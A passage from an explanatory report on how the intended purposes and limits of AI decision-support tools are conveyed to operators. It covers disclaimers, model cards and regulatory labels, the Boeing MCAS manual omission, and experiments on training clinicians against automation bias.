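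The point about strength seems right, since "Some studies have raised questions" could describe a trivial flaw or a fatal one. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested COMPAS on defendants in one Florida county and found that it predicted correctly about 65% of the time, roughly as well as people recruited online. A Wisconsin judge could do more with a local figure like that than with a statement that some studies have raised questions.

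Defenders of the court can reply that the caution comes with limits on use and a duty to give reasons, and that defence lawyers can cite it and appeal courts can enforce it. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), a study of sentencing in Virginia, also found that risk scores changed sentences but that judges often departed from the scores, especially to show leniency to young defendants. Without the score, a judge would still have to predict the offender's future, and would have no written caution about the limits of judicial intuition.

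That reply rebuts the charge that judges are helpless, but it does not show that the caution changes anything. The duty to give reasons is also easy to satisfy, because a judge can always point to the seriousness of the crime. Loomis's judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but the call screener in Allegheny County who said the score had never changed a recommendation was wrong. Nobody appears to have compared Wisconsin sentences before and after the caution, which would be the obvious test.

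Judges also learn from the caution that the tool was made for other decisions, yet the caution appears in a report prepared for the decision they are making. A reader could reasonably conclude that the mismatch cannot matter much, since the court allowed the practice to continue. A deployer that wants staff to take an exclusion seriously should not give the tool's output to the people making the excluded decision.

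### Experiments with AI disclaimers

Many AI products carry a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as an attitude and overreliance as a behaviour, and notes that reliance also depends on things other than trust, such as the wish to save time. A disclaimer could therefore change a person's opinion of a system without changing how they use it.

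In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They randomly told people that an expert AI model had written it, that a human expert had, or nothing about the author. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift, to how accurate people thought the message was or to whether they would share it.

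*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which people watched a fake video of someone appearing to confess to wrongdoing. Many of those who were warned that the video was fake, and believed the warning, were still influenced by the video when they judged the person's guilt.

In both studies people had little other information to rely on. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested disclaimers on advice about questions with right answers. Its 400 participants worked on logic problems from a law school entrance test or estimated quantities from pictures. Each person answered alone, saw a language model's advice and then answered again. Some saw a disclaimer about relying on the advice. Others saw advice with uncertain passages highlighted, or advice that left the final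 answer for them to work out.

These measures reduced overreliance, but in general they did not improve appropriate reliance, which means following good advice as well as rejecting bad. In some conditions people also became more confident after deciding wrongly. A made-up example shows how a disclaimer can reduce overreliance and still do harm. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and people who reject its advice are right half the time:

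| | No disclaimer | With disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people follow | 72 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Wrong answers that people follow | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Final answers that are right | 78 | 74 |

The disclaimer leads people to follow four fewer bad answers from the model, but also to reject 12 more good ones. A provider that reported only the second row would call the disclaimer a success.

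More specific warnings have worked better. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions using an AI search tool. When the tool's answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, had people compare cars using a language model. Colour-coding the figures most likely to be wrong helped them notice errors. Unlike a permanent line at the bottom of the screen, these warnings showed people which answers or figures to doubt.

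General warnings have become rarer in the answers themselves. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put medical questions to successive generations of language models. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to just under 1% in 2025. Given the results above, this loss may matter less than it appears, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a rash now has one fewer sign that its provider may not have intended it to give medical advice.

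None of these experiments tested a label about purpose. "AI can make mistakes" describes performance, and someone can accept it while still holding a false belief about what the system is for. In early 2023, ChatGPT's opening screen listed among its limitations that it "may occasionally generate incorrect information". Search engines also return wrong information, so Steven Schwartz, the New York lawyer who mistook ChatGPT for one, could have read and accepted that warning without realizing that ChatGPT could invent a court case.

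A hospital could run the missing experiment itself by showing half of its doctors the words "Not flagged. Still needs reading" beside unflagged scans. It would then ask all the doctors what a missing flag means and record how often they postpone those scans. If doctors without the label postpone 20% of unflagged scans, the hospital would need about 200 scans in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10%. In practice it would need more, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. It should also check how quickly doctors read the flagged scans, because the tool would be useless if the label made them ignore the queue altogether.

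## Documents for buyers and operators

A warning beside a scan has room for perhaps ten words. That is enough to remind a doctor that an unflagged scan still needs reading, but not to explain which arteries the software covers, how many blockages it misses or what the last update changed. Providers put these facts in documents, which may go to the buyer without ever reaching the person who uses the system's output.

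### Five documents and their readers

| Document | Main reader | When it is useful | Intended purpose | Excluded uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (EU AI Act) | Deployer | Purchase, installation, monitoring | Required item | No separate item, only risks from foreseeable misuse |
| Model card | Developers | Choosing a model to build on | "Intended use" | Same part of the card |
| Model facts label | Clinicians | Before first use, or in a doubtful case | "Uses and directions" | Mainly under "Warnings" |
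| System card | Researchers, regulators, business customers | When a company releases a model | Rarely specific | Usually in a separate usage policy |
| Source attributes (US health-record rule) | Hospital staff | Choosing a tool, or looking it up in the record | "Intended use" | "Out of scope use" |

In the instructions for use, the provider tells deployers and operators what the system is for and how to use it. Article 13 of the EU AI Act sets the minimum content of these instructions for high-risk systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy, and the human oversight measures. Providers must report performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate".

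Article 13 does not specifically require providers to list excluded uses. The closest requirement is to describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider of a sepsis tool could therefore describe the danger of stopping antibiotics because the tool's estimate has fallen, without telling anyone not to do it, though a careful provider will add that instruction.

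The Article also requires instructions that are comprehensible "to deployers", meaning the hospital rather than the nurse on shift. *Article 26*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they use the system according to the instructions, and to monitor it on the same basis. A hospital's purchasing department can receive, understand and file the instructions, while the nurse learns only what the hospital passes on.

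Model cards come from machine-learning research. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019 as short documents to accompany trained models, with intended and out-of-scope uses near the top. One of their sample cards, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, rules out using it to detect emotion because the people who labelled the training pictures had judged how a face looked, not what the person felt. The exclusion is good because it names a tempting use and gives the reason against it.

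A model card describes only one component of a finished product, and the product may have a narrower purpose. Two companies could use the same model for recognising blocked arteries, one in software that reorders a queue and the other in software that helps with diagnosis. The model card would be the same for both, so an operator who found it online could misunderstand what their product is for, even if the card was accurate.

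Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University designed the model facts label in 2020 to give clinicians the essentials about a model on one page, much as a drug label does. Their example was Sepsis Watch, a tool in use at Duke's hospital. Its label states that the tool does not diagnose sepsis and warns against using it in intensive care, or after a patient's first episode of sepsis, without further evaluation.

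AI companies publish system cards when they release general-purpose models. These can run to more than a hundred pages, mostly on safety tests and dangerous capabilities. A hospital might be able to use a system card to find out how often a model invented facts in the company's tests, but not whether the model is fit for drafting discharge letters.

### A health-record rule with three weeks left

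The fullest US requirement to document excluded uses is about to end. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that offers a predictive tool has had to make 31 facts about the tool, which the rule calls source attributes, available to users, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the tool's output, intended use and out-of-scope use among them, and the software can show them in plain language, either directly or through a link.

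On 26 October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency responsible, finalised the rule's removal. The rule remains in force until 28 December, the effective date given in GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that certification will also no longer require developers to manage the tools' risks or keep the source attributes up to date. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from a much larger set of changes, so it does not show what these documents cost.

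ASTP/ONC's original proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 certification criteria and revised seven more, including the one that contained the source attributes. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the source attributes while treating patients, that the burden discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the source attributes, and some commenters pointed out that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose tools and check their safety. The final rule removes only 14 criteria, but it still drops the source attributes.

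The agency's point about clinicians is a good reason not to rely on a long document at the bedside, but it does little to justify abolishing the document, which a purchasing committee may need to read only once. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label, and retail buyers and dietitians also read nutrition labels. The FDA cannot fill the whole gap either, since many predictive tools in health records fall outside its device review.

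Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, while a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the provider offers. Existing documents will still exist after 28 December, but if providers stop updating them, staff may find a plausible description of a version the hospital no longer uses.

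### A one-page label, filled in

The label below is for an invented tool that helps hospital pharmacists decide whose medicines to check first. The tool predicts a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. Some common medicines can harm failing kidneys, and others build up in the body when the kidneys cannot clear them.

| Kidney Review List | Version 3.2, 4 November 2026 |
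|---|---|
| Use it to decide | Whose medicines to review first today |
| Who uses it | Ward pharmacists |
| What the percentage means | The chance that creatinine will rise by at least 26.5 micromoles per litre within 48 hours |
| Which patients | Adults on general wards with a creatinine result from the past 24 hours |
| Which patients not | Under 18 or in intensive care: not tested. On dialysis: the percentage has no meaning |
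| Patient marked "high" | Review medicines before noon |
| Patient not marked | Review medicines today, in the usual order. The kidneys may still be failing |
| Do not use it to | Choose a dose, stop a medicine or approve a scan that needs contrast dye |
| How often it is right | Of 10 patients marked "high", 3 have the rise. Of 10 patients who have the rise, the list marks 7 |
| If the list looks wrong | Work without it and ring extension 4410 |

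The two reasons for leaving patients out call for different responses. A hospital could test the list on 17-year-olds and perhaps extend it to them, but testing could not make the percentage meaningful for a patient on dialysis, because the dialysis machine removes creatinine from the blood.

The label leaves out how the provider trained the model and which hospitals supplied the data. A buyer needs to know both, but neither would help a pharmacist who has 40 patients to see that morning.

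### What real documents leave out

Most real documents would not support a label like this. *How AI should be used in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues, 2024) checked the statements of intended use for 139 radiology products on the European market for six items: the medical condition, the part of the body, the patients, the users, the setting and the way the product works. Only seven statements contained all six, and 78 contained three or fewer. Only 29 specified the patients, and 24 the setting.

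Apart from the name, one company's entire statement was "artificial intelligence software for prioritization of radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities". A radiologist cannot tell from it which body part or disease the software is for, or whether the absence of a mark means anything.

The true picture may be worse, because the companies behind another 46 products did not respond to the request for a statement. But the researchers collected the statements in 2022, when most of the products still had certificates under the older, less strict European law. Among the 32 products certified under the newer law, 31% of statements specified the patients, compared with 18% of the rest, though the newer group is small.

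Of the 56 statements with disclaimers, 13 had one that conflicted with the product's claims. A chest X-ray program, for example, was described as listing suspected findings and marking where they were, but its disclaimer ruled out using it for diagnosis or to help decide on a patient's care. A doctor who accepts both the description and the disclaimer has no use for the findings. Most doctors will presumably follow the description, because it matches what they see on the screen.

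It is easier to find where a product fits into the work in American documents. For *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) read the public summaries of 104 AI products that the FDA had cleared to help interpret medical images. They could sort all the products by intended use, and 59% were for triage only. Another 19% were for detection, which means marking suspicious areas while the doctor reads the image.

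Products for the same disease can have different purposes. All 14 products for bleeding in the brain were for triage, whereas the 14 for breast cancer included triage, detection, diagnosis, and combined detection and diagnosis. A radiologist who changes hospitals could meet a breast program that looks familiar but is meant for a different step. For a few products, the summary was so ambiguous that McNamara and colleagues had to look up further documentation, which an operator is unlikely to do during a shift.

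They also note that the main study the FDA requires for a triage product tests the software by itself. The provider can therefore publish a precise error rate without measuring what doctors do when they see a flag or don't see one.

### When a document is silent about age

In *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026) examined 948 statements covering almost every AI device on the FDA's list in November 2024. Of these, 565 (nearly 60%) did not mention patients' ages. Only 42 had labels that specifically included patients under 18, and five devices were for children alone. US rules on drug labels cover use in children, but the rules on device labels contain no instructions about age.

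Suppose a program marks suspected wrist fractures on X-rays, its documents don't mention patients' ages, and a 12-year-old arrives after a fall. Children's bones have growth plates, bands of cartilage that look like gaps on an X-ray and can resemble a break. One doctor assumes the program covers everyone because the documents don't exclude children. If the provider trained it only on adults, that doctor may get a false alarm from a normal growth plate. Another doctor assumes the program is for adults, like most medical software, and goes without useful help if the training data included thousands of children. Neither doctor has been careless, and the provider could have prevented either mistake by writing "Not tested under 18" or "Tested from age 2" in the documents.

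A buyer cannot always tell from an all-ages label whether a device was tested on children. Zapotoczny and colleagues found 102 devices with such labels, and none of the devices' records listed a registered clinical trial in which a reader could check whether children had taken part.

The 60% figure probably overstates the danger for decision support, because the FDA's list includes scanners and programs that sharpen images, and the patient's age may matter little for some of these. More than three-quarters of the listed devices belong to radiology, where image processing is the most common type. The figure measures how often the documents don't specify patient age, and a deployer still has to judge for each device whether age could change the result.

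### What clinicians ask for

Readers may not find what they need even in a complete document. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do next within their existing routines, while the experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians' needs also varied with their role and clinical setting, so no single document would have suited all eight.

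An earlier paper on clinicians' informational needs used the same 16 interviews, so neither paper can confirm the other. Sixteen people are too few to show how common these preferences are, and asking clinicians what they want does not show what would keep them from using a system outside its intended purpose.

An expert asked about the Kidney Review List might reply that its sensitivity is 70%. A pharmacist can do little with that figure until someone explains that the list will not mark three in ten of the patients who develop the problem, so the unmarked patients also need a review today.

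Mingels and Penders also found that clinicians experimented with AI systems to work out how to use them. This is sensible when the documents don't help, but people may then infer a system's purpose from its early successes, a risk Lee and See described. A pharmacist who tries the list on a few dialysis patients and likes the results may wrongly conclude that it is meant for such patients.

### Do documents change what readers do?

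The encouraging evidence comes from consumers, engineers and volunteers rather than operators at work. The drug facts box, a one-page table of a drug's benefits and side effects, resembles a model facts label. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested it in 2009 by showing people advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one clearly more effective than the other. One group saw the advertisements with the usual small print, and the other saw them with drug facts boxes instead. When asked which drug they would take if both were free, 68% of the people with the boxes chose the more effective one, compared with 31% of those with the small print. A short, well-designed document can evidently change a choice, at least a hypothetical one that people make with the document in front of them.

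In 2021, Karen Boyd gave 23 engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud as they used it to build a model. Eleven also received a datasheet, which documents a dataset the way a model card documents a model. They opened it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The study was small, and raising an issue is easier than giving up a project because of it.

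The best-known test of model cards measured downloads. Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed more than 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found that developers filled in the limitations section much less often than the training section. They then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and downloads rose moderately afterwards. The extra downloads may have come from people the models suited, or from people who should have read the limitations and chosen something else.

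Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong studied something closer to decision support in 2023. Their 225 participants used AI advice to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. The researchers told some of them in plain terms which kinds of case the AI handled badly. These descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them catch the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it where it was better than they were. Such descriptions resemble the label's row on excluded patients more than an overall accuracy figure.

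None of these experiments measured use outside a stated purpose. Everyone in the bird study was identifying birds, as intended. To learn whether the Kidney Review List's label works, a hospital would have to compare pharmacists who have the label with pharmacists who have only the manual. The test cases would have to include a tempting wrong use, such as a doctor asking whether a low percentage makes a full dose safe.

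### The function missing from the 737 Max manual

The strongest evidence that documents matter comes from an accident involving MCAS, software that Boeing added to the 737 Max but did not describe in the pilots' manual. MCAS moved part of the aircraft's tail by itself, so it was not decision support, but pilots still had to interpret its actions and correct its errors.

Boeing first designed MCAS for extreme manoeuvres at high speed, which airline pilots almost never fly. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, since it would operate only far outside normal flight, and the FAA agreed. That year Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where a single faulty sensor could set it off and it could move the tail surface about four times as far, but still left it out of the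 manual.

Boeing had a commercial reason to play down differences from the older 737, because airlines could then move their pilots to the new model without simulator training. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the extension. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other.

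Boeing assumed that pilots could handle a fault without knowing that MCAS existed. It expected them to notice the nose dropping and follow a procedure they already knew for a runaway stabiliser, a tail surface that keeps moving when it should not. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this assumption by simulating only the stabiliser's movement. On the real flights, the failed sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The Lion Air pilots who crashed in October 2018 countered MCAS more than 20 times without identifying what was pushing the nose down.

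Boeing could have explained in two sentences of the manual what pilots should look for. Pilots knew a runaway as movement that does not stop, whereas MCAS pushed, paused and pushed again. Boeing did have some reason to leave MCAS out, since manuals are long and in an emergency a pilot needs a procedure more than an explanation. On the same Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash, another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had cut the power to the tail surface and landed safely.

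Better manuals might not have been enough to prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The flight-control software, MCAS, relied on one sensor, and no manual could repair that design fault. In November 2018, after the first crash, Boeing told airlines that a faulty sensor reading could push the nose down, and it named MCAS soon afterwards. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots who crashed the following March cut power to the motor that moved the tail surface, but they were flying too fast to move it by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

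The case also shows that a decision about a document can remain in place after the reasons for it no longer apply. Leaving MCAS out of the manual was easier to defend when the system acted only in extreme manoeuvres, and nobody reversed the decision when that changed. Kahn and colleagues recommend that companies justify any departure from an established design to the people who already use it. Experienced users need this explanation most, because they have no reason to reread a manual they know.

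### One record, three versions

A buyer, a trainer and an operator need different documents, but separate authors writing from memory will soon contradict each other. The provider can avoid this by keeping one master record, in which each fact about the system has a number, a date and an owner. Every sentence in the three documents then carries the number of the fact behind it. For the Kidney Review List, three facts might appear like this:

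| Fact in the master record | Buyer's version | Trainer's version | Operator's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12. Needs a creatinine result from the past 24 hours | Check what share of your patients have a daily blood test | Case: the last result is two days old. Answer: do not use the list | "Result from the past 24 hours" |
| 17. Marks 7 in 10 patients who go on to have the rise | You still need enough pharmacists to review everyone | Ask: "What does it mean if a patient isn't marked?" | "Not marked: review today" |
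| 21. Not for choosing a dose | Do not count faster dosing as a benefit in the business case | Case: a doctor wants to give a full dose because the percentage is low | "Do not use it to choose a dose" |

The buyer's version is the longest because it must also include the test results, the origin of the data and whatever the law requires. The trainer's version is mostly cases and answers. The operator's version should fit on one page, and the deployer should finish it, since the provider does not know the hospital's extension numbers or when its pharmacists start work.

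Suppose version 3.3 predicts a rise within 24 hours instead of 48. Every percentage on the screen would then mean something different, although the label's layout, its list of excluded uses and perhaps even its accuracy figures could stay the same. The provider changes the fact in the master record and searches for the fact's number to find every sentence that depends on it. Someone who did not write the new sentences then compares them with the record. A language model can draft the three versions, but a person should check every "not" and every number, because a fluent rewrite can omit either.

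Pharmacists who know version 3.2 also need a separate notice of the change: "From Monday, the percentage covers the next 24 hours, not 48." They are the people most likely to skip a new copy of the whole label, and so would miss the change if it appeared only there. The hospital should not switch on version 3.3 until someone has replaced all the old labels. The version number should appear on both the label and the screen so that anyone can see whether they match.

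Updates that leave the purpose unchanged can also need a notice. Suppose the provider raises the threshold for "high" so that the list marks half as many patients. The intended purpose is still to decide whose medicines to review first, but a pharmacist who sees the shorter list may conclude that the ward is healthier. Article 13 requires the instructions for high-risk systems to include changes the provider had planned at the first assessment. For unplanned changes, the buyer can ask in the contract for notice before each update takes effect.

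The provider can check that the versions agree by giving ten of the borderline cases it used to test the statement of purpose to a buyer, a trainer and an operator who have each read only their own version. Differences in detail do not matter, but if the buyer thinks the list may be used for a 17-year-old and the pharmacist thinks it may not, one of the documents or the master record is wrong. This procedure is an untested proposal, but it takes only an afternoon, and the provider can repeat it after every update that changes a fact on the operator's page.

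## Training and qualifying operators

A pharmacist can have an accurate label for the Kidney Review List and still treat a low percentage as permission to give a full dose. A label helps only people who have read it and can apply it to the next patient. Training should teach operators to apply the label, and a qualification should show that they can.

A deployer makes four choices about training. It can teach staff about AI in general or about one system. It can warn them that the system sometimes fails, or let them experience failures during practice. It can require them to attend or to pass a test, and it can do this once or repeatedly. Most of the experimental evidence compares warnings with practice, so there is less evidence about the other three choices.

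### General courses and courses on one system

A general course explains, for example, that a model learns patterns from past cases and can be wrong without any sign of uncertainty. Such a course is useful to staff who move between many tools, and a hospital with 40 AI products cannot run a half-day course on each. But a general course will not teach a pharmacist that the Kidney Review List's percentage is meaningless for a patient on dialysis.

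ICO's *Task 5*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, lists four training topics for people who make decisions with AI: how machine learning works, its limits, its benefits and risks, and how to manage biases. It warns against both relying on a system too much and dismissing it out of distrust, and it tells organisations not to portray AI as human-like. Staff could learn all of this and still not know which decision their system is meant to support.

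American societies for radiology, medical physics and imaging informatics have come closer. In *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, written on the societies' behalf, Kitamura, Kline and colleagues (2025) list what users of imaging software should know, including the use for which the FDA cleared the tool. They recommend reading the FDA labelling to find this. They also say users should have someone to alert if the tool's performance suddenly drops. They deliberately leave the teaching method open, and a radiologist who has read the labelling once may be no better prepared than the pharmacist with the label above the desk.

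### Warnings and practice failures

The best evidence about training methods comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), in which 24 engineering students looked after the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

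The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should check it. During practice, half the students worked with an aid that caught all ten faults. The other half had an aid that missed two of the ten, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had detected faults. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes with an aid that handled nine faults correctly before missing the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the tenth fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures during practice.

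The gap had closed by the next miss, three faults later, when 22% of the warned group and 18% of the practice group failed to notice it. The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. In a hospital, that first failure would involve a patient, so it is better to simulate one during training.

Practice with missed faults did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students followed it, split almost equally between the groups. In an earlier experiment with the same aid, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them look for faults when the aid reported none. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover each function of a system and the ways it can fail. For triage software, that means practising with both false flags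 and missed patients.

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey repeated the exercise with 88 students. All had passed a 45-minute test of finding faults without the aid and had heard the same kind of warning. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 students who had experienced the earlier error followed it (5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20%). All the students were competent at the task, so a test of how well people work without a system does not show how they will work with it.

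Of the eleven students who made the mistake, six had skipped some of the checks. The other five had opened every reading they needed, but four of them seemed not to have taken in what they saw. Telling these students to "check the record" would not have helped, because they had already checked it. Trainers should therefore ask people what they found, as well as whether they looked.

The experiments show that instructions alone do little and that failures encountered during practice reduce errors without eliminating them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review that Manzey wrote with Raja Parasuraman, also in 2010, states that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experimental findings are consistent with this if "prevented" means eliminated entirely.

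It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. In a later experiment, 45 people returned a week after training on a similar simulation. Those who had practised with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis, as the 2008 results would suggest. The differences in trust that training had produced disappeared during the session. This supports repeating the training but does not show how often.

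Even operators who are experienced in the job need practice with the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Many product demonstrations probably build trust in the same way as those first ten mammograms, because salespeople choose cases that the product gets right.

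### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

General AI training did not protect a group of physicians in Pakistan from bad advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual sources.

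Half the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group was which then marked the answers for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The group given flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the other group.

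These averages include three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the flawed advice did not lower scores on those cases, it lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. Only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

A critic could object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, not automation bias. Both groups received advice from the same source, and only its correctness differed. A misprinted textbook or a mistaken colleague might have lowered the scores just as much. To isolate automation bias, a trial could give two groups the same wrong advice and tell one group that it came from a senior doctor. It could also ask physicians for a diagnosis before they see the advice, and count how often they abandon a correct one.

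The objection seems right about what the design can prove, and it matters for training. A course on automation bias might help if physicians knew enough medicine to spot the errors but deferred anyway, but it would not help much if they followed the errors because they lacked that knowledge.

More importantly, the trial cannot measure the effect of training, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. A trial that measured this effect would need four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each split between sound and flawed advice. The effect of the course would be the untrained physicians' loss minus the trained physicians' loss.

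*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* also cannot show whether training helped, because every participant was trained. In this study, another trial in Pakistan, 58 physicians completed up to six cases. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional sources scored 42.6%. The paper concludes that AI education is critically needed, but the trial tested only the effect of access to a model.

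Its other result was that the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could use it, so on those cases they would have done better to defer more often. In Qazi's trial, the physicians with flawed advice scored 73%, and they may have done better than they would have without AI. That is uncertain because the trial had no group without advice for comparison, and the two trials may have used different cases. These results complicate any course that teaches doubt, since it could, like a disclaimer, lead people to reject good advice along with bad.

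### Prompts at the point of use

The next trial, described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), changed what physicians saw while they worked rather than how they were trained. It involved 72 physicians. According to the trial listing on DecenTrialz, they needed at least 10 hours of training on a language model to take part. They judged six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time both groups saw deliberate errors in three of the six.

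One group of physicians saw only the recommendations, while a second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, to set their expectations, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

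The trial tested the two prompts only together, so its results cannot show whether the benchmark figure contributed anything. The rating seems more useful because it identifies which recommendation a physician should doubt, as the more specific warnings did in the experiments on AI disclaimers. It may work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, and other models could probably spot many of them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models with similar training data may make the same mistake and show a green light. A physician who has learned to trust the light would then have less reason to check the recommendation.

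Both trials used models that OpenAI has since replaced. Better models make fewer errors, so physicians get less practice at noticing them, and people tend to check consistently reliable systems less. Training cases with planted errors therefore become more useful as a system improves.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

A larger American experiment shows what happens when skilled people cannot tell good predictions from bad ones. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past patients and rated, on a scale up to 10, their concern that each patient was heading for an emergency. They did this without AI, with a predicted percentage, with notes highlighting the relevant data, and with both. The patient's vital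 signs and lab results were always on screen.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other patients. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of more than 100% means that participants rated emergencies lower than other patients. For example, if nurses without AI rated emergencies three points higher than other patients, a fall of 120% would leave them rating emergencies 0.6 points lower.

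Some of the misleading predictions concerned patients whom nurses without AI had found easy to assess. The highlighted data did little to help, even when it contradicted the prediction. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, and the researchers do not attribute the results to laziness or a decision to defer to the AI. Telling operators to overrule the system when it is wrong is therefore useless unless they have practised recognising its errors.

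Ohio State University's press release, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), presents the study as evidence that good AI and brief training are not enough for safety. That may well be true, but the experiment compared displays, not training courses. Most of the participants were undergraduates, though the analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience. The results more directly support Morey and colleagues' recommendations to test people and AI together and to include cases on which the AI does well, moderately and badly. Trainers can choose practice cases that cover the same range.

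### Patriot and AEGIS

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS use radar to track aircraft and missiles, and can guide missiles to shoot them down. Crews can identify targets by hand, let the system identify them and approve each launch, or let the system fire unless someone stops it. Kahn and colleagues compare the two because the systems work similarly but the services taught their crews to use them very differently.

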